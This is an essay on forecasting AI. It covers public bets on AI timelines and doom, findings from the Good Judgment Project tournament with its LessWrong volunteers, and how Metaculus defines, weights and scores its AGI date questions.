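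It is less clear that the result vindicated the original post. One reader pointed out that a person can give dangerous AI a 30% chance and still refuse a bet that needs 75% confidence to be worthwhile. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them much more likely. The post's author, who had by then retracted it, answered that the AI they feared could be superb at writing software but still bad at driving or handling dishes. Barnett saw a "huge gap" between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and reshaping the economy. Both sides could therefore have kept their main view whether or not the milestones were met.

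Barnett did better against Caplan. ChatGPT had scored a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan believed that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver. In *AI Bet!*, in January 2023, Caplan bet Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan would grade the exams, and Barnett could appeal to Tabarrok if he thought the grades were unfair.

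Three months later GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of fourth place in the class, Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* on his blog, Bet On It. He wondered whether his earlier post about the exam was in the training data, so he tried a midterm from a new course with no earlier exams. GPT-4 got the top mark, and in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* Caplan called it "the real deal". The bet runs until 2029, but it is hard to see how he could win it. Losing it would not show that AI will be as economically important as Barnett thinks, and a reader had complained at the start that passing exams is not an economically useful function.

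Terms can also miss what a bettor actually believes. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, bet on a crash by the end of 2026, with Remmelt risking $5,000 to win $25,000. A crash meant that at least two of these three things happened:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion;
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million;
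- Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Remmelt estimated about a 25% chance of winning, and Marcus Abramovitch put Remmelt's chance at about 4%. By their own estimates, Remmelt's expected profit was $2,500 and Abramovitch's was $3,800. By early 2026 a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* had worked out that a crash under these terms was no longer possible. OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, and both AI companies had already passed their thresholds for 2026. Abramovitch asked for payment.

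Remmelt lost the bet, but it didn't test the kind of crash he thought most likely, in which investment would collapse while customers kept paying for their subscriptions. None of the three criteria measures investment. Remmelt had wanted one that did, but the two bettors struggled to find a measure that a single large deal or a company's choice of funding round couldn't distort. They settled on revenue, which was easier to check.

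In Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if dramatic economic changes set out in the terms happen by the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan makes himself the judge of whether they plausibly have. This allows for misleading official statistics, but Karnofsky has to trust his opponent's judgement.

### Betting on the end of the world

Nobody can collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone, so when Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, the optimist paid first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 to use in the meantime, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030.

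The bet is also a loan, and doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. Greg Colbourn later accepted the same terms from Caplan for $250.

In 2024 Colbourn made a much larger bet with Vasco Grilo, a donor who had become sceptical of spending on existential risk. Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and Colbourn promised €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or his heirs were still alive. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo assumed that shares return 5% a year after inflation, so the €10,000 would otherwise have grown to about €12,000. The bet was therefore worthwhile for Grilo if his chance of being repaid was above 60%. By the same calculation, it was worthwhile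 for Colbourn if he thought the chance of doom was above 40%, and he put it at 50% or 60%.

One commenter thought it a bad deal for Colbourn anyway. He could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and repaid perhaps €15,000, and an ordinary lender wouldn't collect after the apocalypse either. Even someone certain of doom should turn this loan down if cheaper ones are available, so the terms are better evidence of access to credit than of beliefs. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. Loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year, and the rate could rise. His main reason, though, was to show people that he was serious, which makes the bet good publicity but a poor measure of how likely he thought doom was.

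The pessimist might also not pay. The loan is useful to Colbourn because he doesn't have to lock away €20,000 as security. If he already had that much to lock away, he could simply have given €10,000 of it to PauseAI. But without security, Grilo has to rely on Colbourn's honour. Colbourn said he cared about his reputation and thought he had a substantial chance of surviving to need it.

Most of these sums are too small to be much of a penalty for being wrong. Alexander bet a commenter $100 in 2022 that AI image generators would learn to combine the elements of a picture correctly by June 2025, and announced on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast that he had won. One person who accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer said that the money would hardly affect their life and they wanted to show they took their beliefs seriously. For people who write about AI in public, losing a bet may well do more harm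 to their reputation than to their finances.

Some stakes have grown. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, which implies a 20% chance that MacAskill's side wins. The money is not in escrow. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak excludes a rebound from a recession, and the terms also bar counting AI systems as people.

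This bet is about the economic change itself, for which an exam score or a medal is only indirect evidence. It still can't cover the case that worries Yudkowsky most. If AI ended the world before the economy had grown that fast, MacAskill's side would not have won, and Moll and Ho would be dead and unable to collect.

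## The Good Judgment Project and its volunteers from LessWrong

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The tournament produced over a million forecasts on 500 questions, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. Some of the volunteers had heard about it on LessWrong.

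### How the tournament worked

Five university-based research groups competed. IARPA chose the questions, and each group recruited its own forecasters and decided how to combine their answers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists topics including the price of oil, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed. Their score was an average over all the days it was open, so anyone who forgot to update lost points.

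The Good Judgment Project, which won the contest, ran experiments on its volunteers while competing. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which 85 and then 114 questions closed. The project started with 2,246 volunteers, who needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. About five in six were men and three-quarters were American. Those who answered enough questions received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy.

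In the first year the researchers randomly gave each volunteer one of three kinds of training and one of four ways of working:

- **Training:** none, a course on imagining different scenarios, or a course on probability.
- **Way of working:** alone, alone but with a view of how other people's forecasts were spread, in a team of up to 25, or in a prediction market.

The probability course took about 45 minutes. Forecasters learned to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes suggest a probability. They also learned to average estimates from several sources and to watch for common errors such as overconfidence.

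After the first year, the researchers took the five best forecasters from each of the 12 combinations and put these 60 people, the first superforecasters, into five teams of 12.

### What improved the forecasts

The scores below are for the second year and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month. They use Brier's original scale, on which a forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

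| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Untrained people working alone began only slightly better than a coin toss. Teams did better throughout, and their advantage was largest near the end, once members had had time to share news and argue. Training helped people who worked alone, but its results in teams were mixed. Some of the "untrained" volunteers had taken the scenario course the year before, which may have hidden part of the effect of training.

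Tetlock and colleagues estimated that training improved forecasts by about 10%, and that working in teams or markets improved them by about 10% over working alone. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of the project's lead over its rivals. Better statistical methods for combining forecasts improved on a plain average by 35%. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be added together. The project's best algorithm beat the average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%.

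The algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and then pushed the combined figure towards 0% or 100%. This last step, called extremizing, makes sense if forecasters know different things. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is 70%. But someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds to get (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1, which is 93%. If all three had read the same article, 70% would still be right.

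How far to extremize therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which is hard to know. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports one expert's view that extremizing had succeeded in the tournament by luck. One would expect extremizing to improve accuracy a little most of the time but occasionally reduce it a lot.

The superforecasters were much more accurate than the other forecasters. In the first week of a question, they were about as accurate as people working alone were in the last week. But the researchers did not assign people to the elite teams at random, so talent is only one possible explanation. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, Alexander quotes a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and accuracy in the next across all forecasters. At that correlation,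 someone two standard deviations better than average in the first year should have been about 1.3 standard deviations better in the second.

Mellers and colleagues saw no such decline among the superforecasters, so the elite teams probably added to their members' existing skill. Those members also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

Alexander objected to saying that Tetlock had "discovered" that 2% of people are superforecasters. The researchers chose the cut-off, and Alexander saw no evidence of a natural gap between people just above and just below it.

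Much of the superforecasters' advantage came from resolution, which is roughly what Yudkowsky calls discrimination. Training and teamwork improved both resolution and calibration, whereas in the PredictionBook data even the heaviest users showed no improvement. The project's volunteers had advantages that PredictionBook users mostly lacked, including a course, teammates, and a steady supply of questions that closed after an average of 102 days.

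Even good methods sometimes failed badly. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events over four months, and sensibly lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored worse on average than untrained people working alone, 1.44 compared with 1.31, on a scale where 2 is the worst possible score.

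### The recruits from LessWrong

A LessWrong member called XFrequentist posted the project's appeal for volunteers in August 2011. In it, the project complained that people "virtually never keep score" of their forecasts and offered to help volunteers discover their "forecasting batting average". XFrequentist asked in *Get paid to train your rationality*, "Could that be any more LessWrong-esque?" Another member posted the appeal that month in *Philip Tetlock invites participants for prediction accuracy* and thought LessWrong readers might distinguish themselves as top forecasters.

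Several members soon reported that the project had accepted them, and they began to compare their experiences. One answered every question on the first evening, often with 50%, and copied the forecasts into PredictionBook to have a record outside the project's site. Two members found that only one of them had a calibration test at the end of the training, and concluded that they were in different experimental groups.

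One member briefly led the leaderboard with a Brier score of 0.18. Another suspected that the rankings were fake, because their name was missing from a friend's leaderboard, which did list the friend. A simpler explanation is that the project had a separate leaderboard for each experimental group, as Mellers and colleagues report. Friends in different groups would have seen different names, and many people could be near the top at once.

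In May 2012 a LessWrong member encouraged others to join the Good Judgment Project for its second year and mentioned finishing first in one of eight experimental groups. *Test your forecasting ability, contribute to the science of human judgment* puts the total at about 2,400 forecasters, so this member had beaten roughly 300 people. A commenter had finished second on a team that did too badly to appear on the team leaderboard.

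Results like these can't show that LessWrong made people better forecasters. Forecasters who did well had more reason to post about it. And *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of 743 of the project's forecasters, found that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy. If LessWrong attracted intelligent and open-minded people, they might have done well without reading it.

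Morendil, another member, gave the clearest account of going from LessWrong to the tournament. Morendil first came across calibration in Yudkowsky's *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, and applied to the project when it was announced on LessWrong, after publicly estimating probabilities in the Amanda Knox murder case and practising on PredictionBook.

In *Raising the waterline* (2012), Morendil treated the tournament as a test of LessWrong. Members believed that most people were very bad at thinking in probabilities. If so, anyone who had absorbed the site's lessons should do very well with a few basic tools. If they didn't, perhaps members had overestimated their skill with the tools or underestimated other people. Morendil's own first season was not impressive by that standard, ending in fifth place on a team that finished quite low, according to *Raising the forecasting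 waterline (part 1)* (2012).

Some of the tools Morendil recommended also came from outside LessWrong. Paul Hewitt, another forecaster in the project, had pointed out on his blog that favouring the status quo usually leads to better forecasts. Many of the questions came from the news, which makes dramatic change seem more likely than it is. The project's own training covered reference classes, and Morendil used one to forecast a monthly change in the United Nations food price index, checking how often the index had moved by various amounts over the previous year and then raising the chance of an increase because of a drought in the United States. Only three of the nine forecasters did better on that question.

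Morendil's third tool was to ask what would have to happen for the answer to a question to be no. Several teammates had given a 75% chance that the number of registered Syrian refugees would pass 250,000 by April 2013. The count was rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day, and it passed the mark six months early. Morendil suspected that the teammates used "75%" to mean "pretty sure" and had never considered how odd the outcomes in the other 25% would have to be. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about people who say "98% certain".

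Enthusiasm on LessWrong didn't last. In December 2013 Peter Wildeford posted *Good Judgment Project, Season Three*, an invitation to take part. It drew three comments, all from people who had lost interest because of the questions. One compared the questions to asking whether a sack of rice would fall over while an Ethiopian delegation was visiting Ecuador. Another had higher hopes for SciCast, a forecasting site for science and technology.

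A member who took part in the 2014–15 season later wrote about it on LessWrong. They had spent less than half an hour a week on eight of about a hundred questions and scored in the middle of the group, partly because of an unexpected terrorist attack. Their forecasts on Arctic ice and Ebola were better than average, but most of the questions were political, and they decided not to return.

Another participant replied that the project had attracted little interest on LessWrong, maybe because it covered world politics rather than science and technology. A third member objected that a search of the site found 290 mentions. The second participant searched again and found 87, many of them passing remarks or links. Morendil's posts were an exception, so the participant replaced "little interest" with "sporadic discussion", which seems a fair description of four years of posts.

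Nobody appears to have published a count of LessWrong users among the volunteers or the superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues say only that they recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. A handful of people on XFrequentist's thread said they had got in, though others could have joined without saying so.

There is better evidence that Marginal Revolution, the economics blog that Cowen and Tabarrok write, brought in forecasters. Cowen posted the same appeal there at Tetlock's request, in *Philip Tetlock requests your help* (2011). One LessWrong applicant who saw the post began to worry about getting a place. By 22 August the Good Judgment Project (2012) was only adding new applicants to a waiting list. Two years later Tetlock told Cowen that he had "brought us many forecasters over the years (including some 'supers')",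 in an email that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Philip Tetlock’s Good Judgment Project* (2013).

Some of those recruits may also have read LessWrong, so even a count by website might not show how many came from the forum. Others had no connection with either site. The actuary Mary Pat Campbell recalls in *What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project* (2015) that she first heard of the project from a radio story.

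Hanson, who had helped start Overcoming Bias, had a more direct role in the tournament, helping to run a rival team called DAGGRE, which lost. Morendil hadn't known about DAGGRE when applying and thought it might have been an appealing alternative.

### How the findings reached AI forecasters

People who forecast AI could learn from the tournament without taking part. In February 2019, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a review of the project's evidence by Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project.

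The AI Impacts summary lists fifteen things associated with good forecasting, roughly ordered by a combination of importance and confidence in the evidence. A good forecasting record in the same broad subject comes first, followed by making more forecasts on the same question and spending longer thinking. Precise probabilities and Bayesian reasoning, both favourite subjects on LessWrong, are among the last five, and practice is last. Their low rankings may partly reflect thin evidence, but the project offered less support for these habits than for choosing people with good records and having them work hard.

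Kokotajlo particularly recommended the "outside view", which means starting from a reference class before considering the details of a case. Trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the techniques they had used, and only comparison with similar cases was clearly associated with greater accuracy. Kokotajlo noted that questions with an obvious reference class may simply be easier, which might explain the result. Two years later, he advised effective altruists to stop using the term "outside view" because he thought people had stretched it too far and it was doing more harm than good.

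Alexander's review of *Superforecasting* had already brought the findings to many rationalists. He called the book's advice on probability and bias "pretty much the same stuff" as Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong. He thought anyone who knew the essays would learn little from the book, but he valued the project as evidence that the techniques work. Both drew on the same tradition in cognitive science, as he pointed out, so neither side needed to have copied the other. Mellers and colleagues cite a study of calibration training from 1980, decades before LessWrong existed.

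It is much less clear that the findings apply to AI timelines. For the project's first two years, IARPA chose questions, mostly about international politics and economics, that would be resolved before the tournament ended. They stayed open for 2 to 418 days. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, and AI Impacts thought 300 days' warning of an important AI milestone would be extremely useful. But a forecast of when AGI will arrive may have to look ten or twenty years ahead.

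The earlier evidence on long-range forecasts is discouraging. In *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock recalls that the political analysts he had studied found it very hard to do much better than chance beyond about a year. Kokotajlo cites a later, slightly more favorable summary by Tetlock, in which experts' accuracy approached chance at about five years. Tetlock saw no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

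Kokotajlo still thought the project's methods looked like general skills, because people who were accurate on one type of question were usually accurate on others. But those questions all came from the same tournament, and although they differed in region, format and length, none was about a technology decades away. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that the falling price of computer hardware would be fairly easy to predict, but that the appearance of new technologies would be very difficult. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, similarly describes even excellent forecasters as "an imperfect fit for long-term questions".

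As a remedy, Tetlock proposed finding precise, short-term questions whose answers would be evidence about the long-term one. When Kokotajlo wrote his review, Tetlock had not yet tested whether this worked.

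## Metaculus and its questions on the date of general AI

IARPA could use only questions that would close before its tournament ended. Metaculus, which opened in November 2015, had no end date, so its users could forecast events decades away, including the arrival of AGI.

Anthony Aguirre is a theoretical physicist who has worked on the early universe, and Greg Laughlin is an astrophysicist whose research includes how long the solar system will stay stable. According to the site's *FAQ*, they and the data scientist Max Wainwright named Metaculus after the Mentaculus, a probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

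Aguirre had AI in mind from the start. He told Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that he began Metaculus at the same time as the Future of Life Institute and partly to serve it. People who hoped to steer powerful technologies needed to know what was likely to happen, what would change if they acted, and who was good at predicting. The institute funded AI safety research in 2015, and in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Metaculus was therefore connected to AI safety through one of its founders, independently of LessWrong.

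### Who the forecasters were

The founders also looked for users among astronomers. In *Scientific prediction markets* (2015), a poster signing as PAH recommended the site to members of the American Association of Variable Star Observers, some of whom knew Laughlin from earlier exoplanet searches. The notice listed four questions, all about astronomy, including one on the strangely dimming star KIC 8462852.

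About 1,300 people had registered on Metaculus by the time Science News wrote about it in 2016. In an early check of more than 2,000 predictions, events that users had called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. A LessWrong member later examined 3,723 final predictions on 71 resolved questions and found that users were overconfident at the extremes. Events they had called 99% certain happened only about 80% of the time.

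By then the site had other links with the rationalists. On the Future of Life Institute's *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017), Aguirre discussed forecasting with Critch, who hosts the Credence Calibration Game and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Aguirre said that some Metaculus users knew a tremendous amount about a subject but were terrible at making predictions about it, while others who knew less but had practised checking themselves did much better.

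Scott Alexander's readers now hold a yearly contest on Metaculus and suggest its questions. The 2026 contest had a prize pool of $10,000. One regular participant complained that the contest felt less like a break now that forecasting was their day job.

No survey seems to show what share of Metaculus users read LessWrong or Alexander's blogs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* claims only that the AGI forecasts seem to come from people who are unusually interested in AI. This is plausible however they first heard of the site, because users choose which questions to answer. For the same reason, a good record for Metaculus users in general may be weak evidence of how accurate the people who forecast AGI are.

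### From a proposal to a score

Once moderators have accepted a user's question and opened it for forecasting, Metaculus tries not to change the terms, since a change could penalise people who answered the old wording. Only administrators can resolve a question, and they go by the resolution criteria and ignore the background text. They resolve a question as ambiguous if they can't establish what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Nobody gets a score in either case.

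Metaculus administrators have had to give up on some questions. They could not tell whether 100 Russian troops had entered Kyiv in 2022. Another question asked when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, but its author hadn't defined "ignition", a word researchers use in several ways. Metaculus warns that good questions are harder to write about the more distant future. For the few questions it considers most important, it can name a person or group in advance to decide the outcome.

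Users answer a yes-or-no question by moving a slider. They forecast a date by drawing a curve that shows how likely each date is, and can combine up to five simpler curves if they want more than one peak. The median is the date with half the probability on each side.

Metaculus then combines everyone's latest forecasts. It numbers them from the oldest (1) to the newest and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. With 1,900 forecasts, the newest 60 or so carry half the total weight, so a date with "1.9k forecasters" beside it may mostly reflect the opinions of a few dozen people who forecast recently. The site leaves out bots by default and automatically withdraws a forecast if the user hasn't confirmed it for a set period, normally a tenth of the question's lifetime.

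The two main scores are both based on the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with one that treats every outcome as equally likely. For a yes-or-no question it is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability the user gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% earns 0, while one of 80% earns 68 if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. The Peer score is the average difference between a user's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If one user says 80%, the only other user says 50%, and the event happens, the first gets +47 and the second gets −47.

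Both scores are averages over the time a question is open. In Metaculus' example, a user makes no forecast on the first day of a five-day question, then says 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the last. If the answer is yes, the daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27.

This system gives users little reason to keep a forecast about AGI up to date. Someone who made a forecast in 2020 has still received no score for it. If AGI arrives long before the scheduled closing date, the remaining days will count as zeros, so neither a good forecast nor a bad one will change a user's score much.

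### Two bundles of tests

Metaculus has two main questions on the date of AGI, one about the first "weakly general" AI system and a stricter one about the first "general" system. For each, forecasters predict when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce a single system that can pass four tests.

| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
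| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

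In a Turing test, judges converse with people and a machine and try to tell which is the machine. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind, and no program ever won its silver medal. Metaculus's administrators looked at old transcripts, saw that judges had tested the chatbots with Winograd schemas, and concluded that the test must involve reasonably well-informed judges who are trying to expose the machine.

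A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" the suitcase. The SAT is an American college entrance exam. The system has to read the exam questions from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 Atari game in which a player must do many things right before scoring any points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little guidance.

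The single-system rule stops a developer from connecting four specialised programs and calling the result general. The system must also be able to explain what it is doing, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*.

Manifold Markets' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the general AI question on a site where people trade with play money, can be settled in three ways, not all of which require running every test. Somebody can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, a system's developers can state confidently and credibly that it would meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote.

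### One awkward clause

A system that has to pass four tests qualifies only when it passes the hardest. Suppose that by some year a system has an 80% chance of passing each test. Its chance of passing all four is 41% if the results are independent, and 80% if a system that passes any one test always passes the others. Once a system is certain to pass three of the tests, the forecast depends only on the fourth.

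Forecasters have disagreed about which test that is. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, picked the Turing test for weakly general AI because it is the only one of the four tests with an opponent. On the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system rule.

By February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick had counted three of the four tests as met, with only the Atari game left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But the question requires one system to pass all four tests, and that count credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

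Other clauses could also make the question hard to resolve. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that any leading model had been trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, or that its developer would say so. They also pointed out that a judge can unmask a chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because one with safety training will refuse and explain why. A company could remove this behavior to win a Turing test, but it has little reason to build a chatbot that pretends to be human, so the date might slip by years.

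The clause about developers' statements partly solves this problem, because a company that is sure its system could assemble the Ferrari does not have to run the test. But it is then hard to judge whether the statement is credible, since AI companies benefit from impressive announcements. The developers must say that the system meets the listed criteria, not just that it "is AGI".

Another, more general defence of odd tests is that their results are easier to agree on. Aguirre said on the 2017 podcast that a good prediction should leave everyone agreeing afterwards on whether it came true, and that this is surprisingly hard. People can probably agree on whether a chatbot has explored 24 rooms, even if few care about that for its own sake. They are much less likely to agree on whether it "matches people across most intellectual tasks".

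When a LessWrong post cited Matthew Barnett alongside an earlier Metaculus definition of AGI, he replied that the definition was out of date. He thought his new question defined AGI more thoroughly and clearly. It replaces the earlier set of requirements with one Turing test that lasts at least two hours. All the judges and human participants must be experts on current AI and how it fails, and all of them must try to expose the machine. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants, which is one person if there are five.

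Barnett's version drops the Atari game and the model car. It relies on the judges to find whatever the AI can't do, so Barnett doesn't have to guess its weaknesses years in advance. But everything now depends on imitating a person, which a well-behaved chatbot may fail to do for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. Somebody also has to recruit a panel of experts and run the test.

### What passing would mean

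80,000 Hours considers the general AI question too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other AI. A system could do remote office work or help with research long before it could assemble a model car. 80,000 Hours also considers the question too loose because none of the tests requires the system to pursue a goal over a long period or have a new scientific idea, so an AI could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

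One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly pointed out that every task in the two bundles is short, so a system could pass them all without being able to complete a long project. The commenter thought the questions could also resolve too late, after a very powerful system had already appeared. So critics can't turn the Metaculus date into the date of an economic transformation by adding or subtracting a few years.

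Some users may glance at the title and enter the year they expect AGI by their own definition, instead of forecasting when an AI will pass the tests. One forum member considered this a sign of "epistemic rot" on a site that exists to make people read the criteria. If many users do this, the awkward clauses in the criteria affect the forecast less, but the forecast also loses the precision they were meant to provide.

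Metaculus has separate questions about what would follow general AI. In a listing from around mid-2026, users expected that five years after AGI about 40% of the US population would have a job, compared with roughly 60% today, and that world output would be growing by 7.4% a year. They gave human extinction within those five years a 1% chance. These forecasts come close to what critics of the tests want to know, but far fewer people made them. The employment question had 28 forecasters, the growth question 35 and the extinction question 168, compared with about 1,900 for the date of general AI.

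When Filan asked Aguirre how useful Metaculus had been to the Future of Life Institute, he answered, "Surprisingly little." He said that once people have defined a question carefully, a forecast of 80% rather than 70% hardly ever changes a decision. He found more value in working out what one needs to know and turning it into a question that can be settled. He made an exception for AGI, because he thought a date of 2030 rather than 2035 makes a big difference to people who work on AI safety. But people quote the forecast date for AGI far more readily than the definition of AGI it depends on.

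### How the dates moved

The Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020 and later October 2042. The Decoder reported that about a year after that, it was January 2026. When a trader opened the Manifold market on weak AGI, the Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025. The question stayed open after that day passed. By around mid-2026, the median was 3 September 2027, with a 50% chance that the date would fall between September 2026 and November 2029.

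A median forecast should be too early about half the time, so one miss is only weak evidence against the forecasters. They may have predicted the progress of AI roughly correctly but misjudged how soon anyone would get a chatbot to complete *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The forecast date for general AI has moved even further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the median forecast as about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. It adds that the question's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. The other figures below come from 80,000 Hours and Metaculus.

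| When users made the forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about 2070 |
| Early 2025 | 2027 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 |
| Around mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 |

Most of the fall came before 2025. Since then the median has moved two years later and then more than two years earlier, all within about eighteen months. Such quick swings are a reason for caution about treating forecasts of 2030 and 2033 as importantly different.

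Some changes in the forecast may have come from new forecasters as well as new evidence. In spring 2022 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that about 60 forecasters had joined an AGI question within days, raising the total by about a fifth. The commenter suspected that excitement about newly published AI models, alarm on LessWrong and attention from Alexander's blog had drawn them in. Under the current weighting, 60 newcomers in a group of 360 would have about four-fifths of the total weight if none of the others updated, so an influx of worried readers could have largely determined the date.

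The 2022 drop is the clearest sign that the rationalist sites could affect the Metaculus date directly, by sending people to the question. Those people weren't necessarily wrong. The new models were evidence about AI, and people who had just read about them may have been better informed than someone who had entered a date two years earlier and never returned. The drop also turned out to be part of a longer decline.

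Taken together, the forecasts also oddly place superintelligence before general AI. In the mid-2026 listing, Metaculus users expected the first superintelligent AI to follow weakly general AI by 28 months. Counting from September 2027, the forecast date for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. Medians don't have to add up, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. But if many users do expect superintelligence before an AI that can hold a two-hour conversation and assemble a model car, the model-car requirement is probably the reason for the later date.

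### The record on AI questions

In March 2023, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.126 across Metaculus's resolved yes-or-no questions, and the Metaculus Prediction, a forecast the site has since retired, had 0.120. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to users with good records and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. For questions that resolved in 2021, the scores were 0.108 and 0.107, respectively.

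These averages cover the whole time each question was open. By default, the site's track-record page showed only how accurate forecasts were when questions resolved, which lowered the community's score to about 0.09. People often know or nearly know the answer by then, so the average over the whole period is a better guide to questions about the distant future.

The record on AI was worse. In 2023 a critic noticed that the community's score on the page was 0.237 for questions in the "artificial intelligence" category, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The critic scored 33 of these questions separately and got 0.230. About 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions had resolved yes, so always saying 36.5% would have scored 0.232. Users didn't know that figure in advance, but their reading and arguing seem to have helped them very little on these questions.

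Three Metaculus staff members replied that this category was only a small part of the record. They added the site's other AI categories, for a total of 64 yes-or-no questions and 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users. The community scored 0.207 on these questions, and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182.

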